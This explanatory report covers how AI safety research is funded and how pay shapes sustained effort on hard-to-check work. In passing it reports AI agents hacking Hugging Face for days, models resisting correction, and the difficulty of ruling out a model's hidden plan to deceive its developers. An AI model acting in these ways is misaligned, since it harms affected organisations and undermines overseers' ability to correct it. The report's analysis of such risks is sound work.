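# Funding sources and sustained effort in AI safety research

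## Who pays for AI safety research and what the work asks of people

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Its best-known branch, alignment, tries to make systems do what their developers intend. Other branches start from the possibility that alignment fails. Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it works against its operators, and interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are research problems, and many people now earn a living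 working on them.

Some of this work gives results quickly, such as investigating a specific incident and writing a report on it. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

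Other parts of the work can take years with little to show. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method will still work in a system far more capable than today's cannot run the experiment, because that system does not exist. She can test smaller models and argue from them, or try to prove something general, but a proof with a missing step does not establish the result. If the work succeeds in preventing a disaster, nobody can observe the disaster it prevented. Such work is also hard for outsiders to check, which changes how people respond to being paid for it.

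### Three sources of money

Lab funding is money that an AI company spends on its own safety staff and computing, out of revenue or investors' capital. The company also gives up whatever else it could have done with the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. Extra computing for safety has to come from one or both of the other uses, and the best choice in the model depends on how much customers gain when the company finishes its capability work. If they gain a lot, the company should take the computing from customers and leave capability research alone; below a certain threshold, it should draw on capability research as well. In the baseline version, moving customers' computing to safety early on lowers the probability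 of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. Both starting probabilities are assumptions, so the model is more useful for showing how safety research competes with products for computing inside a company.

A grant is money that a foundation, donor or government gives for research without owning the result. Independent wealth means that a researcher has enough money of their own to work without a salary or grant. A rich person who pays other people to do research is making grants, even if the money is their own.

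The source of research money does not always determine the terms on which a researcher receives it. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a non-profit that makes grants, but the value behind them comes from an AI company, OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake. This report classifies funding by its terms because they determine who can stop the payments and who can change the researcher's task.

Funding also comes in different forms. Company staff get a salary and usually shares that vest over time, so employees who leave lose any they don't yet own. A project grant pays for a stated plan, usually over one to three years. For example, AI Forge, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders that the grant platform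 Manifund keeps up to date. A people-based grant funds a person or group, who may change the plan. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund works this way, with €50 million that the investor Jan Beckers has committed over three to seven years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of the investor Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting safety inspections between leading AI companies. Retroactive prizes reward work that already exists. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid out $75,000 this way by the end of September 2026. Some support comes as donated computing instead of money. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing that it values at $250 million over five years, which will support many experiments but won't cover researchers' living costs.

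### What counts as sustained effort

Money could affect whether a person starts work on a hard problem, how many hours and how much attention she gives it, and how many years she stays with it. Suppose Ines, a mathematician with a teaching post, wants to find the conditions under which a training method guarantees that a model's reports of what it has computed are true. She expects this to take six years, with nothing worth publishing in the first three.

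A company could recruit Ines into AI safety research with a single offer of salary and shares, perhaps with access to unreleased models as well. A grant could also bring her in, probably at lower pay. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants on a large scale, gives people up to $200,000 to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. If Ines had enough money of her own, she could resign without anyone's approval, but no one would be recruiting her.

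A company pays a researcher for all her working hours and decides how she spends them, so it can put off her work on a proof if it urgently needs a monitoring tool. A grant frees her from teaching, but applications and reports take up some of the time she gains. If she lives on her savings, she controls all her time, though she may end up spending some of it on easier work.

The forms of payment differ most when the work takes years. A two-year project grant runs out before Ines has her first publishable result. She can apply again with little to show, or she can choose a smaller problem that fits the grant. A people-based grant would let her change course when her first approach fails, though it also has an end date. Vesting shares give her a reason to stay at the company but no particular reason to stay on the proof, since she keeps earning them if her manager assigns her to other work.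 Savings have no renewal date and last as long as her spending allows.

These are possibilities rather than findings, but they show why the number of people who enter the field, the hours they work and the years they stay need separate treatment. A programme that brings in a hundred people who leave after a year does a lot for entry but almost nothing for a problem that takes six years of work. Most of the public figures are budgets and headcounts, which provide little information about hours and none about how long people stay.

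### How much money there is

The table gives the main sums as of autumn 2026. Most of the figures come from Manifund, whose compiler warns that many are best guesses. The figures for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest grantmaker in the field, come from its announcement. The figure for the award to LawZero, a non-profit that the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, comes from the Canadian news site BetaKit. Dollars are US dollars unless marked otherwise.

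| Payer | Sum and period | What the figure covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168m in 2024; $351m in 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) | Commitments, some of them for several years |
| Coefficient Giving | About $1bn in 2026 | The same areas, or all catastrophic risks; accounts differ | Planned |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m in 2026 | "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence | Estimate; no list of recipients by 1 November |
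| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m in 2025; $200m in 2026 | Other donors' money that it directs | 2026 is a target from a page since withdrawn; may overlap with other rows |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34m in 2025; $63m in 2026 | Main grant round, mostly AI risk | Recommended sums; 2026 overlaps with Coefficient Giving's main donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m in 2025; up to $100m in 2026 | 2026 covers all its focus areas, animal welfare among them | 2026 planned |
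| Astralis Foundation | About $100m in 2026 | AI safety and governance, mainly in Europe and Asia | Planned; over $60m raised by August |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45m, first round, 2026 | Projects that its evaluators recommend | Expected; shares donors with the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m in 2025; $20m in 2026 | Academic research on AI safety | 2026 is an estimate |
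| Canadian and German governments | C$300m, announced 2026 | LawZero alone | Awarded; no split or term given |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27m in total | Alignment research | Pooled from government, companies and foundations; overlaps with other rows |
| Nvidia | $250m over five years from October 2026 | Computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents | Promised; Nvidia's own valuation |

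Manifund's own table, which adds several smaller funders and omits the last three rows above, totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals cover more than research, since much of the money goes to policy work, training programmes and new organisations. Some of the money also appears twice. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. BlueDot, which has its own line in the table, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Manifund thinks the repeats do not change the general picture, which seems right given the size of the totals.

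The larger uncertainty is in Coefficient Giving's funding, the biggest number. For 2025, Manifund adds up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists and gets $409 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for a narrower set of areas. For 2026, Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving describes it as money for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, in addition to its biosecurity funding, which had passed $150 million by September. Coefficient Giving presumably knows its own budget, but outsiders cannot yet check it because the public lists showed only about $287 million for 2026 by the autumn. Those lists left out its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

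A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million runs over two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, runs over three. The jump in commitments from 2025 to 2026 therefore overstates how fast the work is growing.

The field still depends heavily on one fortune. Coefficient Giving makes up about 72 percent of Manifund's total for 2025 and about 54 percent for 2026. The drop depends largely on the OpenAI Foundation and Longview giving as much as Manifund expects, and those two figures are among the least certain in the table.

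Governments are newer to funding AI safety research at scale. BetaKit reports that LawZero will use the Canadian and German money to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada. It is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor and restrain other AI systems. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, though two governments are now among its main backers. The British money is harder to classify because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all pay into it. Nobody has published how much each gives.

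For independent wealth there is no total at all. A researcher who lives on savings leaves no grant record.

### What the companies spend

There seems to be no published dollar figure for any AI company's spending on safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but this phrase doesn't specify an amount.

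The nearest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing goes to safety monitoring. The 6 percent figure is the better reading, because EconoTimes' account is more specific and ties the 12 percent to research and development that AI systems drive themselves.

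The company's accounts give a rough upper limit on its spending on computing for safety research. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Six percent of that spending would be about $540 million in six months. If the July week was typical, the true figure must be lower, because the $8.95 billion also covers running Claude for customers. But the estimate leaves out salaries, and some safety research needs many people and few chips. Even a fraction of $540 million would be well above what most of the foundations in the table give in a year.

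Headcounts are no more certain. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The summary points out that the count comes without a definition of safety work, and a stricter or looser one could change the number considerably.

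Olson's count for all four companies is out of date in any case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, most of them from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The second group alone is more than a quarter of Olson's count. Not all of these people will be doing research, because the effort also includes replacing outside software and building computing clusters that are harder to break into.

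## Why hard-to-check work responds differently to pay

Economists analyse pay with principal-agent models, in which a principal (here the funder) pays an agent (here the researcher) but cannot see how hard the agent works. The funder sees only a result, such as a paper or a solved problem, which depends on luck as well as effort. Tying pay to results gives the researcher a reason to work harder, but also makes her income depend partly on luck.

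### One task with a noisy result

In a simple model, a researcher does one kind of work. If she puts in effort t, her output is t plus a random error with mean zero and variance s. The funder pays her a fixed sum plus a share b of her output. The effort is as unpleasant to her as losing ct²/2 in money, so each extra unit is harder than the last. She also dislikes risk, so she values an uncertain income at rb²s/2 less than its average, where r measures how much she dislikes risk.

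One more unit of effort earns her b and costs her ct, so she stops at t = b/c. The joint gain to funder and researcher is then her output, minus the cost of her effort and the cost of the risk she bears:

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s/2

The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money from one of them to the other. The share that makes the joint gain as large as possible is

b = 1/(1 + rcs)

This is the simplest case of a formula that *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) derives for any number of tasks. Suppose r and c both equal 1. The best share is 0.8 if the result is a fairly exact guide to effort (s = 0.25), but it falls to 0.2 if the result is a poor guide (s = 4). A funder who kept the share at 0.8 in the noisy case would do worse than one who offered no share. The researcher would produce 0.8 on average, but her effort would cost 0.32 and the risk would cost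 1.28, for a joint loss of 0.8. With no share, she would do nothing in this model and the joint loss would be zero.

In safety research, s includes the mistakes of whoever judges the work. A score on a standard test leaves little room for such mistakes, but two experts may disagree completely about a conceptual argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs where results build up from steady effort. Working on a proof for six years is a different kind of job, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to anyone's actual pay.

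### Two tasks, only one of them measurable

Most jobs involve several tasks, and paying for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. This is called the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. These teachers may teach the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity or clear writing.

Ines, the mathematician who wants to prove when a training method guarantees truthful reports, could face the same problem. Suppose her funder wants the proof and some benchmark papers, which present models' scores on standard tests. The funder can count papers but can't measure progress on the proof. Suppose also that Ines will happily work 40 hours a week for her salary alone and finds both tasks equally tiring per hour. On a flat salary, she has no reason to refuse the funder's preferred split, say 30 hours on the proof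 and 10 on papers.

Now suppose the funder adds a bonus for each paper. Only time spent on papers earns Ines the extra money, so she moves all her time to them and perhaps works a few more hours. If the project is worthless without the proof, the funder has paid more for nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat salary is best in such a case, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. A perfect measure of the papers would not help, because the harm comes from having no measure of the proof.

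This result holds only if Ines would do some work without a bonus. Otherwise, a flat salary would buy neither papers nor a proof. Flat pay therefore depends on finding people who want to do the work, which may be harder than designing a bonus.

The assumption that she switches completely is less realistic. A mathematician who cares about her proof would probably give up only some of her time on it. Let m be the value of one more unit of measurable work, u the value of one more unit of unmeasurable work, and k the amount of unmeasurable work she drops for each extra unit of the measurable kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-task formula then becomes

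b = (m − ku)/(1 + rcs)

where c now allows for her shifting time between the tasks. With m = 1, u = 2, r = c = 1 and s = 0.25, the best share is 0.8 if she drops nothing (k = 0), 0.4 if she drops a quarter of a unit, and zero if she drops half a unit. Beyond that, the funder would ideally penalise papers. But k can also be negative. If running benchmarks supplies Ines with examples that she needs for the proof, a reward for papers helps the proof too. A funder considering such a bonus should therefore find out whether the measurable work feeds the other work or just competes with it.

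Funders can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, giving the measurable ones to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another. An AI company could put monitoring tools and theory in separate teams. An employer can also restrict outside work, which makes more sense the harder it is to measure what employees do for the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. This evidence fits the theory, but it comes from sales work, which has little in common with theoretical research.

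### Paying for attempts that will probably fail

Even if Ines spends all her time on the proof, she still has to choose how to approach it. She can use a method that usually yields something, or try a new one that will probably fail but could work much better. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice over two periods, each ending in success or failure. The agent can shirk, use the conventional method or try the new one, and the payer sees only the outcome.

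In Manso's numerical example, shirking succeeds 25 percent of the time and the conventional method 50 percent. The new method starts with an expected success rate of 30 percent. One success raises that estimate to 70 percent, and one failure lowers it to about 13 percent. An agent who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the conventional method if it fails.

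Suppose both methods take the same effort, and measure pay in units of what one period's effort costs the agent. The cheapest contract that gets her to use the conventional method pays 4 for every success. Under that contract, exploring would earn her 3.44 on average and the conventional method 4, so she wouldn't explore. Manso's formulas give a quite different contract for a payer who wants exploration:

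| Outcome | Total pay, conventional method | Total pay, exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success, then failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 4 | 4.67 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.67 |

The exploration contract pays an agent more for failing twice than for succeeding early and then failing. An early success is more likely with the conventional method, so rewarding it would steer her away from the new one. An early failure is some evidence that she tried the new method, but a shirker would usually fail early too, so the payment for it has to stay small, and most of the reward comes after two successes.

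The payer also has to commit to the whole contract in advance because, with these numbers, no series of one-period contracts can get the agent to explore. A reward for early success leads her to use the conventional method, and a reward for early failure alone makes shirking attractive. The threat of dismissal after a failure discourages shirking but also makes the conventional method a safer choice, so it helps only if shirking tempts the agent more than the conventional method does.

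Exploration isn't always worth paying for. In this example it yields an average of 0.86 successes over the two periods, against 1 for the conventional method. If the agent stays with whichever method looks better after the first trial, exploration's average total is higher only from the fifth period on. Manso points out that exploration is worth more when the work goes on for longer, or when a whole team can use what one member discovers. Exploration therefore suits a research field better than a team with a deadline.

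Some evidence suggests that such contracts work. Manso cites a laboratory experiment he ran with Florian Ederer, in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success encouraged innovation. He also describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank set the team a target failure rate of 30 percent, but only 10 percent of its trials failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people may not believe a promise to tolerate failure.

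A harder problem in applying Manso's model to safety research is that everyone in the model can recognise a success by the end. A funder can easily tolerate three years in which Ines publishes nothing, but to reward her in year six, the funder needs someone who can tell a correct and useful theorem from one that is wrong or irrelevant. Manso allows for a partial remedy. If the payer has some information about which method the agent is using, pay should depend on that as well as on results. A funder who follows the research closely could therefore pay Ines partly for making a serious attempt.

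### Who should choose the direction

In Manso's model, the payer already knows whether to ask for exploration. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) studies when to leave the choice of strategy to the scientist. In its model, a line of research has several stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, the scientist looks at the latest idea and finds out which of two strategies she would enjoy. The practical strategy completes the stage with probability p, and the alternative never does.

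In this model, a scientist in academia follows the strategy she prefers, while a firm makes her follow the practical one. She knows this beforehand, so she asks the firm for higher pay. "Academia" here means only a binding promise to leave the choice to the scientist, so a people-based grant outside any university would also qualify.

Let q be the probability that she prefers the practical strategy anyway, z the money that would make up for having to follow the strategy she dislikes, and V the value of completing the stage. Control by a firm raises the chance of success from qp to p, a gain of (1 − q)pV. It also raises her expected pay by (1 − q)z. The firm should therefore have control when

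pV > z

For example, if the practical strategy succeeds 10 percent of the time and the researcher would need $100,000 to compensate her for following a strategy she dislikes, the firm should take control only if the completed stage is worth more than $1 million. This value is small at the start of a long line of research because many later stages could still fail. It grows as stages succeed, so control should pass to the firm once and stay there.

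Aghion and colleagues give an example of a research line with eight stages, where it is best to leave the first three to academia. The line then has a 7.8 percent chance of reaching the end. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4 percent, because the firm has to pay scientists for their lost freedom and so hires only about two for the second stage. The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumption that academic scientists cost nothing, which lets academia employ as many as it likes.

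The assumption that scientists give up pay for freedom has better support. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of new biology PhDs with several job offers. Jobs that let them follow their own research agenda or encouraged them to publish paid roughly 20 to 30 percent less. The study covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job, so it leaves out anyone who would refuse to work under direction at any salary.

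Freedom has a further advantage if the alternative strategy sometimes opens a new line of research. A firm may ignore it because the payoff is too many stages away, even if the research would be worth pursuing at academic wages. In that version of the model, scientists should keep control for longer.

The firm in the model compares strategies by their value to itself, but most of the benefit of an AI safety result may go to people outside the company. A manager could then have good reason, from the company's point of view, to move Ines off a proof that would be worth a lot to everyone else. The manager also has to know which strategy is practical. Aghion and colleagues consider a version of the model in which finding this out takes effort, and the more effort it takes, the less often managers intervene. Hard-to-check work might therefore leave company researchers freer in practice than their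 contracts suggest. But the company cannot commit to leaving them alone, and managers have more reason to step in as a project gets closer to paying off.

### Does pay weaken the wish to do the work?

A flat salary works in the multitask model only because the researcher wants to do some of the work anyway. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, and many have argued that payment can weaken it, or crowd it out. Someone who is paid for a task she already enjoyed may come to see the money as her reason for doing it, and lose interest when the money stops. If this happened to Ines, a badly designed reward could leave her less motivated even after the funder withdrew it.

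Psychologists ran more than 100 experiments over about 30 years on whether rewards reduce intrinsic motivation, and reviews of them reached opposite conclusions. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce found that the negative effects of rewards were limited and easy to prevent. Five years later Deci, Koestner and Ryan found pervasive negative effects. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called the 1994 review seriously flawed. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* argued the other side.

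*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a later review, examined how motivation and incentives relate to performance when both are present, which is a more useful question for funders. It combined 183 sets of results covering about 212,000 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people also had incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. It was the better predictor of quality, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly when rewards depended directly on performance than when the link was indirect. The review concluded that motivation and incentives are "not necessarily antagonistic".

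These findings are correlations, so they can't show that a bonus destroys interest in the work, but they are evidence against the strong claim that money and motivation can't coexist. The distinction between direct and loose rewards is probably the useful part for safety research, since a bonus per paper depends directly on each result, while a salary or a long grant depends only loosely on any one of them.

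Crowding out is also easy to confuse with the multitask problem. If Ines neglects her proof after her funder introduces a bonus for papers, she may have lost interest in the proof, or she may only have shifted her time to papers to earn the bonus. Ending the bonus would help distinguish the two, because she should return to the proof more slowly if the bonus weakened her interest than if she had only shifted her time.

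### What to expect from each source of money

The models lead to different expectations for each funding source. A fair test has to compare researchers of similar ability and interests, because people who like long problems may choose different funding.

AI companies mostly pay salaries, which avoids the most direct form of the multitask problem. But if promotion depends on visible output, it can work like a bonus for papers, and managers can redirect staff at any time. Company researchers are therefore likely to spend more of their time than similar researchers elsewhere on work that finishes quickly and that colleagues can check, and the difference is likely to grow when a product release is near. If company researchers stay on problems with no checkable result for as many years as people with open-ended grants do, this prediction is wrong. The model of Aghion and colleagues also implies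 that safety researchers will ask for more money to work under direction. Evidence that they accept directed and undirected jobs at the same pay would count against the model.

The length of a project grant should matter more than the yearly amount, because researchers who need a renewal have a reason to choose conventional problems. Evidence that researchers choose equally risky problems on one-year and five-year grants would contradict this.

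People-based grants should produce more failures and more unusually good results, because a bad start doesn't end the researcher's funding. If they produce only more failures, either the funder chose the wrong people or Manso's model doesn't apply here. Their success also depends on choosing recipients who would work hard without a bonus. If funders added rewards for countable output and the quality of hard-to-check work then rose sharply, that would be evidence against the multitask argument, unless the countable work had helped the hard-to-check work.

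Retroactive prizes pay researchers only after they succeed, so they provide no income during early failures. They are therefore likely to attract mainly people who have another income, and to draw them mainly to problems where a judge can recognise the answer. Both predictions would be wrong if a prize drew many people without other support into years of conceptual work.

A researcher who lives on her own money faces no renewal and no manager, so she will probably stay longer on one problem and choose from a wider range of problems. Some of the problems she chooses will be useless to anyone else, because nobody can steer her away from them. If self-funded researchers abandon hard problems as quickly as people on short grants do, grant deadlines are probably not why the people on grants give up. We can't tell from these models whether wealth would make her work more or fewer hours. In Holmstrom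 and Milgrom's model, for instance, a person's dislike of risk stays the same however rich she becomes.

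## How well funders can judge safety results

Manso's model assumes a payer who can recognise success. How well a funder of AI safety research can do that depends on the kind of result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs a research fund and so has to make such judgements itself. Their paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether a crisp task has been done correctly, while a fuzzy task has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photo contains a bus without being able to define one. The difficult tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

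Systematic errors are worse for a funder than the random errors in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. Averaging the judgments of more reviewers reduces the effect of independent mistakes, but if the reviewers all share the same mistake, adding more of them only makes the funder more confident in it.

### From test scores to arguments

The table sorts five common kinds of safety result. The costs and times are rough estimates.

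| Result | Who can check it | Cost and time | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | Anyone with the model and the test | Some computing; minutes to hours | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Demonstrated failure in a model | Anyone who can run the model and read its answers | Hours to days | Whether the failure matters, or will occur in stronger models |
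| Interpretability claim | A team with the model's internal data and the skills to use it | Weeks to months of skilled work | Whether the explanation is complete and holds for other models |
| Formal proof | A few specialists, or software if the proof is in a formal language | Weeks or months by hand; often minutes by software | Whether the assumptions hold for real systems |
| Conceptual argument | Experts, who may disagree | Days to read; perhaps years to settle | Whether it is right at all |

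Test scores are easy to check, but a researcher can raise a score without fixing the behaviour behind it, for example by training the model on questions that closely resemble the test. A demonstrated failure is also easy to confirm, because other people can enter the same prompts and see what happens, but it may be of little use. Many applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund wanted to show that current models sometimes resist correction. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Max Harms, who manages the fund, calls such demonstrations easy and not very interesting.

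Some interpretability claims are easier to test than others. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Other researchers can test this by removing the direction and checking whether the refusals stop. A claim that a model has no hidden plan to deceive its developers is much harder to test, because a team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

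The steps of a proof can be very easy to check, but it may be very hard to tell whether the result applies to real systems. If Ines, the mathematician from the earlier examples, writes her proof in a formal language, software can check every step. But suppose her theorem assumes that training always finds the best possible model for its objective. Real training usually stops short of that, so the theorem could be correct and guarantee nothing about any system in use. To decide whether this difference matters, a funder needs experiments or a convincing argument.

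Arguments are the hardest to judge because nobody can safely run the decisive test of an argument about very capable AI, which would be to deploy such a system and see whether it causes harm. An argument can be abstract and still be testable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, which was abstract but which they could test.

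Funders also have to decide whether a whole line of research deserves money. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that are hard to supervise. One reason is that separate studies can share a flaw. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a training method is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all used the same small models and the same kind of test, a single flaw could make all ten wrong, and that chance could be as high as 20 percent. A funder who reads each study carefully and finds no mistakes could still be far too confident.

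### The dispute over whether funders can tell

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to write about AI risk. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that funders can't pay brilliant people from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He wrote that these people made their names in fields with fast, clear feedback and may not do as well without it. He also thought they wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad. In his view, funders couldn't tell either unless he evaluated everything for them, which he didn't have the stamina to do.

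Yudkowsky thought that almost everyone in the field had chosen problems on which they could appear to succeed. He predicted that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise and obscure what little progress was being made. Funders expect to give more than that in 2026 alone, so his prediction is close to being tested, though his argument implies that most people couldn't judge the result.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify alignment research produced by AI systems. Christiano thinks the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practice checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. If he is right, this should help funders too, though he was not writing about them. He does agree with Yudkowsky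 that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people move towards whatever is most tractable.

The two disagree more sharply about feedback. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, since they can build small models of alignment failures and set standards for interpretability that current methods don't meet. But he also thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not expose bad ideas in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. Funders face the institutional problem because they can pay for excellent experiments and still have nothing that forces them to stop paying for poor ones.

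Checking a result can be much easier than producing it and still be too hard for the person who has to check it. If a researcher needs six years to produce a proof and a specialist needs three months to check it, checking is 24 times faster, but a foundation employee with 40 applications to read still can't do it. Checking is also sometimes harder than producing. For instance, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

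John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was living on a grant, worries about the effects of funding from people who can't judge safety results. His *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) reports that grantmakers had run short of money. When a commenter suggested asking governments for funding, Wentworth replied that he would rather the field had no funding than public funding.

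Wentworth thinks that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, the money would attract a flood of projects that are about alignment only in name, because politicians can't judge the research. These projects would soon make up more than 90 percent of the field. The typical researcher would then decide which work gets attention and whom politicians consult. New people would learn from the poor work, and good researchers would have trouble finding each other. He thinks cancer research has survived something similar because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment research has no equivalent.

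The commenters who disagreed said that universities have long supported specialised research that politicians don't understand. One credited France's strength in mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded posts. France had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. Others said that machine learning still makes progress even though the field has grown huge, and that private grantmakers also rely mostly on superficial signs of quality.

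The university example answers part of Wentworth's argument well. A politician doesn't need to understand a proof if he can give the money to people who do. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, as another commenter noted, and machine learning researchers have test scores. These examples therefore support public money for Ines's proof more than for a conceptual argument about systems that don't exist yet. Wentworth replied that a field that works only on problems with good feedback will neglect the most dangerous ones.

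His evidence is thin. The 90 percent is a guess, and the cancer comparison rests partly on how few cancer treatments pass clinical trials, which could mean that cancer is hard to treat. The sums are also very different, since Manifund's total for 2026 is under 2 percent of $100 billion. His argument is strongest as a warning that handing the decision to experts works only if they can recognise good work themselves.

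### How reliable expert reviewers are

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees to test how consistently reviewers judge papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 percent. That figure is low partly because both committees rejected most of the submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about 57 percent. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about 78 percent, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

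The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often that year's papers had been cited. Review scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

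Grant reviewers have a harder job because they judge a plan instead of a finished paper. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' earlier records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications.

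Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20 percent, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these would be productive. The two findings are compatible, because scores can separate strong applications from weak ones without reliably ranking the strong ones. But a funder with money for one application in ten has to choose among the strong ones.

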